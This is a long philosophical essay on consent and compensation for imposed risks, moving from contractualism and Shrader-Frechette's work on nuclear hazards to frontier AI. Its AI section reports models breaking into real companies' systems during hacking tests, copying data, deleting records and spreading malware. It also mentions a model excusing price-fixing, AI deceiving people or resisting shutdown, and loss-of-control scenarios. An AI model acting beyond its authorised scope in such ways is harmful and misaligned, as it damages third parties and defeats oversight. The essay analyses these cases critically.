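Contractualists do not regard this as a weakness. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. This test does not require anyone's actual consent. It depends on whether some individual has a stronger objection to allowing the act than anyone else has to forbidding it, and contractualists do not let many small benefits to different people add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

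The answer depends on whether one judges a risk before or after its outcome is known. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick judges it by each person's prospects beforehand, an approach called ex ante contractualism. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About a thousand children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but Frick argues that nobody could reasonably reject it in advance, because it gives each child the better prospect.

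Frick's children all face the same danger for the sake of the same benefit, but a plant's neighbours and customers usually do not. Suppose that a power plant saves a million households $100 a year each and gives 250 neighbours, who buy none of its electricity, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. American agencies value small reductions in risk at roughly $10 million for each death avoided, so each neighbour's risk is worth about $1,000 a year. The customers' savings total $100 million a year, 400 times the $250,000 total for the neighbours' risk. But a contractualist compares one person with another, and a neighbour's $1,000 outweighs a customer's $100. The owner would have to make the plant at least ten times safer or pay the neighbours, and paying them would cost each customer 25 cents a year.

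This comes close to what Shrader-Frechette wants without giving anyone a veto. The two views differ over the neighbour who still says no after the owner has offered the money. A contractualist may call that refusal unreasonable. But the $1,000 figure is an average drawn largely from the wages of people in risky jobs, and she thinks assessors are too quick to treat those people's agreement as consent. Doctors rely on what a patient would have wanted when the patient is unconscious and cannot answer, but they may not operate on a competent patient just because a reasonable patient would have agreed. Similarly, hypothetical consent seems a fair basis for imposing risk on passing pedestrians, whom nobody could ask, but a poor one for imposing it on 250 people who live beside the site.

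Judging risks by people's prospects beforehand also permits too much. If researchers could develop a vaccine only by performing lethal experiments on a few children chosen by lot, the plan might improve every child's prospects, yet the researchers would have to kill an unwilling child when the time came. Frick discusses this kind of case and adds a condition to exclude it, roughly that each step of the plan must also be justifiable to the people it affects when they are known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the approach still has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by how things turn out. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that contractualists who consider only prospects beforehand cannot explain why the eventual victims are owed compensation.

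Judging by outcomes brings back the problem of forbidding almost everything. Someone who dies in a road accident has a far stronger complaint than a driver who would have had to take the bus, so driving seems to be prohibited. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, defends judging by outcomes as a viable option but has to look for a way to stop it from forbidding valuable activities.

Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, tries to separate risk from direct harm by asking which aims an action is consistent with, whatever the agent intends. A careful driver's conduct is consistent with the aim that no pedestrian is harmed. A person who fires into a crowd, or an owner who disconnects an alarm to save money, cannot easily pass that test. The test is good at identifying carelessness, but a carefully run plant that puts all its danger on one poor settlement would pass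 it, and the owners' carelessness was only part of Shrader-Frechette's objection to such plants.

### Exchanging risks

Like Shrader-Frechette, Hansson starts his own solution with a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks an equitable system of risk-taking can override this right if it works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I may drive past your house, and in exchange you may drive past mine. The two sides need not exchange the same thing. A person who never drives still benefits from ambulances and from food delivered by lorry, and she may impose other kinds of risk on drivers.

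This handles stoves and toasters better than any threshold does. It explains why nobody asks the neighbours for permission to use them, since each household accepts a little danger from the others and gains the same freedom in return. It also explains why a low probability matters but does not settle the question. People can exchange small risks more or less evenly, but a settlement exposed to a risk of catastrophe has no equivalent risk to exchange for it.

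It is harder to say who should decide what counts as an advantage. If officials decide, they are once more telling residents which risks to accept. An economist could claim that almost any plant eventually benefits its neighbours through growth and tax revenue. Hansson blocks the crudest version of this claim by requiring an advantage for the individual and not just for the community. For the Louisiana plant, the test would depend on what a household in Forest Grove got in return, which was very little on Wigley and Shrader-Frechette's account of the jobs.

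### How far the requirement reaches

Some of Shrader-Frechette's wording leaves her open to the objection that requiring consent would forbid almost everything. In *Risk and Rationality* she proposes "to aim at obtaining free, informed consent from all potential risk victims", and says that only those affected have the right to consent. But she also writes that a technological society cannot avoid all risks. These claims are consistent only if consent is not a veto, and the book contains most of what is needed to show that it isn't.

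The consent requirement does not cover risks that people choose, but some risks are neither fully chosen nor fully imposed. *Collective Decisions Involving Risk* (Dobell and Parson, 1986) describes a US National Research Council classification that places workplace and consumer-product risks between the two, as risks that several parties create together. Pedestrians choose to go out but do not choose the traffic. Because the danger to them is partly imposed, driving is not exempt as a chosen risk, and whether the requirement covers it depends largely on what counts as a "serious" risk.

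Shrader-Frechette sets no numerical threshold for a serious risk, and could hardly do so given her objections to thresholds. Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests a different kind of limit, which includes a ban on risking reparable harm on a scale no one could realistically repair. That would cover the contamination of a whole region. Reparability cannot define seriousness by itself, because an ordinary car can also do irreparable harm by killing someone. On a workable reading, a risk is serious when the possible harm is grave and the people exposed do not share in an even exchange of such risks. The consent requirement would then apply to a reactor or a waste dump but not to most careful driving. This reading adds to Shrader-Frechette's text, though it fits the cases she chose.

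Even for serious risks, the consent requirement is prima facie, so a project's proponents may still be able to justify going ahead despite a refusal. This leaves some freedom to people who impose risks, who could hardly leave home if they had to avoid every danger to others. Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that the ethics of risk has to take account of their rights as well as the rights of the people exposed.

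Negotiation then replaces unanimity. The parties bargain within uniform environmental standards, which no community may trade away for money. If either side sees more to gain from the courts or from obstruction, Shrader-Frechette proposes an adversary proceeding instead. Scientists and laypeople would argue the case under the conditions she sets for a fair negotiation, and the final decision would go to "some democratic determination", probably a representative one. Her example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council had a citizens' board, made up almost entirely of laypeople, review the safety rules for research on recombinant DNA. The council unanimously approved the board's recommendations, and the research went ahead with extra safeguards. The residents had not consented individually, and a voter who chose a councillor for her views on schools has not authorised a laboratory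 next door, although the councillors and their families at least shared the danger.

Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Wisconsin had already set aside local land-use controls for hazardous facilities while requiring developers to go through mediation, negotiation and arbitration. Shrader-Frechette describes these states as pioneers, although she opposes pre-emption (a state's overruling of local decisions) where it replaces bargaining. She says local opponents have plenty of other ways to win. About half of the attempts to site oil refineries in the preceding ten years had failed because of public opposition, and no large metropolitan airport had found a site since Dallas-Fort Worth. Communities thus already had something like a veto in practice, and the country had not come to a standstill. But the same figures can support the objection, since some of those refineries and airports may have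 been worth building.

### What could outweigh a refusal

Shrader-Frechette's requirements are prima facie, so they need an account of what can override them. She rejects the two answers officials usually give, holding that neither a small probability of harm nor efficiency is enough by itself, for reasons that are part of her case for equal protection. The most useful clue to what could override the requirements is her reply to the objection that if risks always required consent, public vaccination would be impossible. She answers that people who refuse vaccination endanger others, and that their right to consent ends where other people's right to bodily security begins. She compares requiring vaccination to taking a gun away from someone likely to misuse it.

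This reply applies more widely than she seems to intend. She uses it to separate vaccination from technology, but refusing a technology can also endanger others. If residents block a reactor and the utility burns coal instead, people downwind breathe the smoke. If every county refuses to host a nuclear waste site, the waste stays beside the reactors, where other people live. Anyone who accepts her argument about vaccination should therefore accept that a refusal may be overridden when it would leave others in greater danger.

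She can still keep this exception narrow. Refusing a reactor does not by itself cause anyone to burn coal, because the utility makes that choice, and she thinks there are often less dangerous ways to provide the same benefits. Her rule on the burden of proof would require the utility to show that those alternatives would not work before overriding the neighbours' refusal. Showing that they cost more would not be enough.

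A refusal could also be overridden because the burden is unavoidable and the person refusing has been asked to carry only a fair share. Shrader-Frechette uses the phrase "inverse tragedy of the commons" for people's attempts to escape their share of public burdens that serve essential purposes, such as airports, roads and waste facilities. She thinks a main task of risk management is to distinguish these cases from those in which people are right to resist. Where a risk can be neither avoided nor compensated, she says, society must find an equitable way to distribute it, which will probably include some form of compensation. Her position here is very close to Hansson's. Existing waste is an unavoidable burden because somebody must live near it. The Louisiana enrichment plant does not qualify, since it is avoidable if existing plants can meet the demand, and the company's method of choosing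 a site gave little weight to the people closest to it.

Who decides matters as much as the grounds for the decision. A company that profits from a plant will tend to conclude that there is no alternative to it. Shrader-Frechette's preference for a panel without conflicts of interest helps with this bias, but she doesn't say how the panel should weigh one group's refusal against another group's danger, so two honest panels could reach different verdicts on the same reactor.

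The exception for other people's safety also leaves room for arguments from efficiency. Cheap electricity lets poor households heat their homes, and some would otherwise fall ill, so a utility could restate a saving of money as a saving of lives. Sometimes this would be true, and dismissing it would mean ignoring real deaths because they are hard to trace. A panel could reasonably ask the utility to show who would be protected, how many, and why helping them pay for heating would not work as well. Advocates of a vaccination programme can usually answer such questions, but someone who claims that growth is good for everybody's health would find it much harder.

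## Could people consent to the risks of frontier AI?

A panel that has to decide whether to override a refusal needs to know whose refusal counts. For a reactor, it is mostly that of the people who live nearby, since an accident harms them first and worst. The people at risk from frontier AI are not concentrated in one place. It may harm its users, non-users affected by what others do with it, people in countries with no influence over its developers, and people not yet born. Shrader-Frechette did not discuss AI's risks to these groups, so applying her four conditions for consent (disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and competence) to them extends her argument beyond the cases she studied.

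### What a user agrees to

Someone who opens a chatbot account accepts its terms of service, usually without reading them. For consumer products, these terms typically warn that answers may be wrong and limit what the company must pay if a user relies on a wrong answer. The warning is true and useful, but it covers only harm to users from their own conversations. It doesn't describe what the same model might do when other people or the company use it.

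Developers' safety reports, often called system cards, contain far more. They describe the tests a developer ran before release, including some unflattering results. Anthropic had disclosed, for example, that its model Claude Fable 5 made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It judged this behaviour more serious than what its earlier reports described, and admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect anything so severe. A careful reader of the earlier reports would have known that the models could be reckless in pursuit of a task, but not how severe that recklessness could be.

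A company cannot disclose what it has not discovered, and Shrader-Frechette's condition allows for this by requiring people who seek consent to share what they know and be especially open about what is uncertain. Anthropic now writes that nobody has yet worked out how to build tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use. Showing users that statement would do more for consent than publishing further test results, assuming the developer isn't also withholding things it does know, which is a separate charge.

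Understanding is harder to secure. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 46 percent use AI tools at least weekly. Just under half of respondents judged correctly whether AI can already deceive people, and fewer knew whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. But people can consent if they know what bears on the decision, as a patient can agree to take a pill without knowing pharmacology. Someone who wants help with a letter may need to know little more than that the answer could be wrong and that the company may keep the text. Most adults can probably consent to that part of the risk, provided that no employer or school requires them to use the tool. The same can't be assumed of children, many of whom use chatbots.

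### Choosing an AI prescriber

Utah is testing AI in medicine, where consent is a familiar practice. A state programme lets companies apply for temporary relief from particular laws while they test an AI product, and patients can choose AI for some prescriptions through it. The first company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs used for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients pick a prescription they have had before and answer clinical questions, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that the company must tell patients they are dealing with AI and that physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients.

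In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that prices start at $4.99 a month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

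The twelve-month contract with Nolla, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This protects consent as well as compensation, because a patient who has to sign away the right to sue is agreeing to more than the treatment.

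Patients in these pilots come close to meeting Shrader-Frechette's conditions. They know that the prescriber is an AI, they have made this kind of decision before, and they can go to a doctor instead. In April, Utah approved a pilot for psychiatric renewals that admits only stable patients who already have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. That rule is presumably there for clinical safety, but it also excludes some people whose illness might impair their judgment.

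PYMNTS also cites a state estimate that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. Some of them may be unable to get a prescription except through the AI, which would make their choice like that of a worker who takes a dangerous job because there is no safe one. This doesn't justify closing the pilot, which adds an option without removing any. But the state could better judge whether patients choose the AI voluntarily if it checked whether those who can easily see a doctor also choose it.

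The larger gap is in disclosure. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Eric Bressman (2026) calls the Doctronic pilot an experiment and the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. But a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A volunteer in a medical trial would expect to be told all of this, not only that they are talking to an AI. The rest would be easy to add to what patients are told, since the state has already published it.

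### Systems entered without permission

The organisations whose computers AI models entered during tests in 2026 had no chance to consent to the risk. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three similar cases. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January.

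In all four cases, a Claude model was attempting a hacking exercise that an outside firm had built. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the model connected. One model mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ended up on fifteen outside systems, and the model then entered a security company's database.

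Other developers had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta's admission that its model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

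Nobody had asked these organisations for consent, so there is none to examine for flaws. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the first three organisations had not detected the activity and learned of it from Anthropic. In July the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

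Connecting a computer to the internet isn't consent to intrusion, even though anyone who does it knows that intruders will try to get in. Security firms normally get the owner's written permission before they test a system. Requiring consent would hardly cause paralysis here, because testers can confine an exercise to machines whose owners have agreed. None of the four sets of instructions stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The company also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The risk was therefore avoidable, and Shrader-Frechette's requirement is strictest for avoidable risks.

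Outsiders share the tests' aim of finding dangerous abilities before the public encounters them. But this doesn't count in the developers' favour, because the benefit didn't depend on exposing the outsiders to risk. Anthropic runs these exercises before release, so a company that sought consent only when it launched a product would have asked too late.

Other people who don't use AI are easier to ask for consent than the victims of these incidents. *The Right to AI* (2025) points to loans and university admissions, where AI may shape a decision about someone who never chose it. A bank can tell an applicant that it uses a model and offer a human decision instead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper about ways AI could kill everyone, describes a hypothetical society with a general taboo against general-purpose AI doing anything that affects a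 person who has not agreed to the effect beforehand. The AI can only suggest actions for a human to approve, or act in contained settings.

Such a rule would have forbidden the test incidents, and the Utah pilots already follow something like it. It requires consent for each action rather than for the model's existence, so asking is practical whenever the AI acts on an identifiable person. It doesn't help with effects that no single action causes, such as a fall in wages across a profession. A fraudster who uses a model to deceive pensioners wouldn't obey it either, and nobody can get the victims' permission in advance because nobody knows who they will be.

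### People without a vote

The companies that build the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China. A shopkeeper in Malawi can lose her savings to a fraud that one of these models made easier, and would share in the harm from any global catastrophe, but she cannot vote for the legislatures that could restrain the developers. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people who cannot make decisions about an AI's risks depend on those who can, and are therefore at risk of domination by them. This applies even if the shopkeeper never loses anything, because her safety still depends on decisions by people who don't answer to her. Her position resembles that of the residents of Forest Grove when the company sought support in Homer.

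Future people are even less able to consent. Nuclear waste may harm people who will exist, but if AI caused human extinction, the people who would have lived afterwards would never exist. They could neither consent nor complain, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong them. This puzzle doesn't arise in less extreme cases, such as one company or government using AI to entrench itself for centuries. The people born under it would live with the results of a decision they had no part in.

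For nuclear waste, Shrader-Frechette proposed keeping the decision reversible so that later generations could reconsider it. The same reasoning favours AI models that can be withdrawn. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes a related point about people alive now, that the consent of the governed includes the power to revoke it. It proposes collecting individual reports of problems after release so that the public can raise them together. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. However, a downloadable model leaves users in Malawi less dependent on a foreign company's goodwill, so making AI easier to revoke may increase the dependence that Douglas et al. describe.

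### Elections, laws and consultations

Nobody can ask every person on Earth for consent, so the remaining option is to ask populations. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, accepts, as Hansson does, that giving each person a veto would stop technical progress, but he maintains that AI companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population at large. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Since then, residents in many places have fought data centre construction, but mostly over land, electricity and water, so a candidate who wins by opposing a data centre has no mandate to decide whether anyone may release a model that can break into computers.

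Laws can be more specific than elections. Utah's legislature created the programme behind the prescription pilots by statute, an office negotiated terms with each company, and each patient then decided whether to take part, so representative and individual consent reinforce each other. Frontier models are rarely released through a similar process. Most legislatures have never voted on whether companies may deploy them, and have either left deployment lawful by default or attached conditions to it. The absence of a prohibition is weaker evidence of a public decision than a vote is, particularly when the technology changes faster than legislatures act. Neither a law nor an election can give consent on behalf of people in other countries.

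Citizens' assemblies are good at providing the understanding that elections lack. An assembly brings together randomly chosen people, gives them time and access to experts, and asks for a recommendation. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. The assembly's members were well informed, but the authority to approve the change belonged to the electorate. An assembly on AI without a vote to follow it would give a government good advice, but its members would have no more right to accept a danger for their neighbours than the task forces that Shrader-Frechette studied.

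Companies have also consulted the public themselves. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the public's principles emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than the company's own did. It also argues that a company's openness about its principles gives it no democratic authority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the further difficulty that the principles most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who disagreed with them.

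The more basic limitation, where risk is concerned, is that Anthropic asked participants how the model should behave, but not whether the company should build or release it. Their problem was the opposite of the one Hansson complained about, which is that consent lets people accept or reject an option only after someone else has designed it.

### What the polls show

Pollsters do ask people whether anyone should build more powerful AI. Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published the results. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description also listed what such systems might do and mentioned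 that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

The pollsters classed 64 percent of respondents as "not bought in". This group included the 30 percent of all respondents who thought that nobody should ever develop the technology. The rest of the group wanted it only after confirmation that humans can control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent were "bought in", meaning that they favoured normal business processes or going as fast as possible. For "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans across many tasks, 56 percent were not bought in and 17 percent were bought in. Even so, 83 percent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

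A newer survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), polled 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch sounds like something without drawbacks, so we learn little from that last figure about what people would give up to have one. Both surveys also come from organisations that favour stricter rules, though the margins are wide enough that different wording would probably not reverse them.

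These poll results would not amount to consent even if they were reversed. Respondents give an opinion about a technology described in a paragraph, knowing that nothing will happen as a result, and they cannot take back their answers when the facts change. Two thousand people also have no authority to accept a danger for anyone else. Nor do their answers always reflect a settled choice. Nearly three-quarters of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so many must have supported both.

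A poll is better evidence of refusal than of consent, because in Shrader-Frechette's account agreement has to be informed but refusal does not. A large majority against building superhuman AI under present conditions is therefore hard to reconcile with any claim that the public has agreed to it. The majority may still be wrong about the danger.

She also observed that the people best able to understand a hazard tend to refuse it. The survey's evidence on this is mixed. Among respondents who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 79 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, so high scores and alarm about AI were likely to go together anyway. Respondents who work in AI may know the technology best, though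 they also earn their living from it, and 52 percent of them supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in any other group.

The Future of Life Institute released these results alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The first signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

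The two conditions resemble the two parts of "informed consent", since scientific consensus would give the public something reliable to agree to. The Statement also follows Shrader-Frechette in requiring that a hazardous project be justified before it goes ahead. But it doesn't specify how much support counts as "strong public buy-in" or which public must give it, and advertising can produce buy-in, as the nuclear utilities hoped it would in Nevada. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that no developer had been asking humanity whether this was acceptable and that the institute had. However, the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans. The institute's condition would also not apply to current models, including those that entered other people's computers.

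### Use, permission and precedent

Supporters of rapid deployment can answer that people have already shown what they want. Nearly half of American adults use AI every week, mostly by choice, and elected governments that could have stopped the companies have not done so. Electricity, cars and the internet also spread without anyone asking the whole population, and few people would now give them up. If their inventors had needed everyone's agreement first, the poor might have waited longest for the benefits.

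People's use of AI is the weakest part of this answer. Even among daily AI users in the 2025 survey, only 39 percent supported unrestricted development, so many people use AI without endorsing how companies develop it. More importantly, people who never use AI are still exposed to its risks, since they can lose data to a model that broke into a hospital's computers. If a risk is the same whether or not someone uses the product, using it cannot show that they accept the risk.

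Permission from elected governments counts for more. Shrader-Frechette would leave disputed cases to "some democratic determination", so a legislature that heard rival experts and then voted to allow frontier AI would have done much to meet her demands, at least for its own citizens. By her argument, a legislature that never considered the question would have done much less.

The argument from precedent is a version of the revealed preferences method, which Shrader-Frechette rejected because earlier generations may have had their risks forced on them. Coal smoke and road traffic killed many people who had never agreed to either. Precedent does show that prior consent would be a new demand, and anyone who makes it has to explain why AI differs from electricity. The best explanation is that a town could refuse electricity, or wait and see how it worked elsewhere, whereas a loss of control over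 a very capable AI might kill people everywhere at once. Someone who thinks this outcome is fantasy can consistently treat AI like any earlier technology. Much of the disagreement about consent is therefore about whether catastrophe is a real possibility.

### The taxi and the operating table

People who do take catastrophe seriously still disagree about consent. Häggström asks his readers to imagine being in a taxi with their family when the bridge ahead starts to lift and the driver offers to jump the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, which was then imminent. He grants that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion people at risk and nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds.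 Unlike the taxi passengers, those people were not asked whether they accept the risk.

He also warns against judging one release at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction for continued AI development. If every new model carried that risk separately, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under half (0.98³⁵). Anyone seeking the public's consent would therefore have to ask about the whole course of development, because people might reasonably accept the risk of each release but reject the combined risk.

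The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that served human interests could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have 1,400 if all went well, because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third. In his fuller models, safety research reduces the danger over time, and a short pause before launch is often the best choice.

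In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and calls the omission elitist. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The criticism is a little harsh, because Bostrom set out to calculate which timing would serve people's interests, not who may choose it, and he denies that his results alone imply any policy. But his own comparison to surgery invites the objection, because a surgeon needs a competent patient's consent even when the operation would lengthen the patient's expected life.

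The calculation also gives people more reason to want a say. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how likely the 1,400 years are, how much a person values distant years against near ones, and what they care about besides their own survival. Reasonable people will disagree about these. Bostrom himself finds that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A dying patient can accept the risk of surgery without imposing it on a healthy one, but launching superintelligence would expose both to the same risk.

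Bostrom's argument is strongest when used against people who refuse to accept the risk. Shrader-Frechette allowed public authorities to override people who refuse vaccination, because their refusal endangers others, and a young majority that blocked superintelligence might be leaving old people to die of diseases it could have cured. The comparison isn't exact, since a person who refuses a vaccine may infect others, while a person who votes against superintelligence doesn't cause the diseases it might cure. For the argument to work at all, it would have to show that no safer alternative would do, which is the standard she would set for a utility that wants to build a reactor over its neighbours' objections. Bostrom mentions the possibility that specialised AI could find effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence, though he doubts that this would happen quickly. He calculates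 that such a breakthrough would make it worth waiting longer for superintelligence, in some cases for decades, while researchers reduced the danger.

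## What is owed to people who bear a risk, and could AI developers pay it?

Shrader-Frechette thinks that people exposed to a technological risk are entitled to both consent and compensation. These are separate requirements, just as a patient who agrees to surgery can still sue a surgeon who operates on the wrong knee. She asks for two kinds of compensation. Ex ante compensation is payment for being exposed to a risk, whether or not anything goes wrong, as when a refinery pays the families beside it $500 a year to live with the danger. Ex post compensation is payment after harm has happened, as when a tank explodes and the company rebuilds the families' houses.

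Her main reason is that it is unfair for a few people to bear the dangers of something that benefits everybody else. Uncompensated risk also distorts prices. If the refinery pays nothing for the risk it creates, its petrol is too cheap, and people buy more of it than they would if the price covered all the costs. Extra pay for dangerous work is the most familiar ex ante payment, although she doubts that everyone who accepts it has really consented.

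In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette compares payment with other ways of protecting people from somebody else's decisions. People can keep enough savings to absorb a loss, but this ties up their money and leaves the cost with the victim. They can shift the loss to an insurer or, through the courts, to whoever caused it. She prefers insurance to lawsuits because an insured victim usually doesn't have to sue. Removing the danger protects people most thoroughly and is the only one of these measures that helps someone who would otherwise die.

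### Harm that no payment can make good

Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a harm incompensable if no amount of money could make it up to the victim. Death is the clearest example, because a court can award money to a widow but not to the person who died. Thomson writes that people who negligently cause such harms "cannot square accounts with their victims", however fair the courts are.

Shrader-Frechette concludes that an industry that can't adequately compensate or insure its potential victims may not impose the risk on people without their free informed consent. Her main example is nuclear power. By her account, the US government accepted that a reactor accident could kill 150,000 people, and that all existing and planned American reactors together had a 1 in 4 chance of a core melt over their thirty-year lifetimes. Most core melts would kill far fewer than 150,000 people. About half the core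 melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but little radiation escaped. Still, her argument requires only a significant risk of death, and she admits that borderline cases would be hard to decide.

Her argument has a gap, because she treats imposing a significant risk of death as imposing an incompensable harm. Most people who bear a 1 in 10,000 risk of death come to no harm from it, and they can spend whatever they receive for bearing it. So it may be possible to compensate people for the risk beforehand, even if nothing can compensate them for death.

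Asking who sets the price leads to the same conclusion. Someone who accepts $1,000 to run a risk has shown that she prefers the money and the risk to having neither. Without her agreement, the company sets the price, as under Nozick's idea of permitting some risks in return for compensation. If she dies, no court can correct that price. Consent therefore matters most when the person cannot be paid afterwards.

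Hazards researchers disagreed in the 1980s about whether a company can spend money on compensation instead of safety. *Equity and Compensation*, an introduction to five papers on managing technological hazards, summarises the dispute. Howard Kunreuther argued that compensation can substitute for reducing a risk. Roger Kasperson replied that it cannot restore people to their condition before the hazard existed, so regulators should first reduce the danger as far as practicable. Shrader-Frechette is closer to Kasperson, because she would not let a community accept money in exchange for weaker safety standards.

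### The cap on nuclear liability

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 with encouraging private investment in nuclear power. Shrader-Frechette reports that even the industry's main lobby, the Atomic Industrial Forum, admitted that no major company would have started generating nuclear electricity without the cap.

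In 1990 the law could require the owners of the 110 American reactors to pay up to $63 million per reactor after an accident. Together with private insurance, this capped compensation at about $7.2 billion. In *Burying Uncertainty* Shrader-Frechette compares that sum with the expected cost of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which she puts at $283 billion to $358 billion. The cap would have covered less than 3 percent of it. Victims would bear the rest unless Congress chose to pay it.

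She also argues that a government contradicts itself if it recognises a right to redress for injury but caps that redress at a few percent of the loss, and that a cap weakens the incentive to be careful. The Department of Energy wanted the same protection for the waste store at Yucca Mountain, where the risks were much less well understood than those of reactors. The department's record gave people little reason to trust it. After radioactive contamination at its Fernald plant in Ohio, officials had relied on sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody may sue a government without its permission. She finds it inconsistent to welcome a law that protects industry from the market for liability and then complain when regulators interfere with the market to protect the public.

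The comparison with Chernobyl probably exaggerates the shortfall. The Soviet reactor lacked the kind of containment building that American ones have, and an estimate of a whole country's losses includes items that victims could not claim in court, such as electricity the country could no longer generate. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan is a better guide. The plant's owner, TEPCO, has paid more than ten trillion yen in compensation, several times what the American scheme would provide even now.

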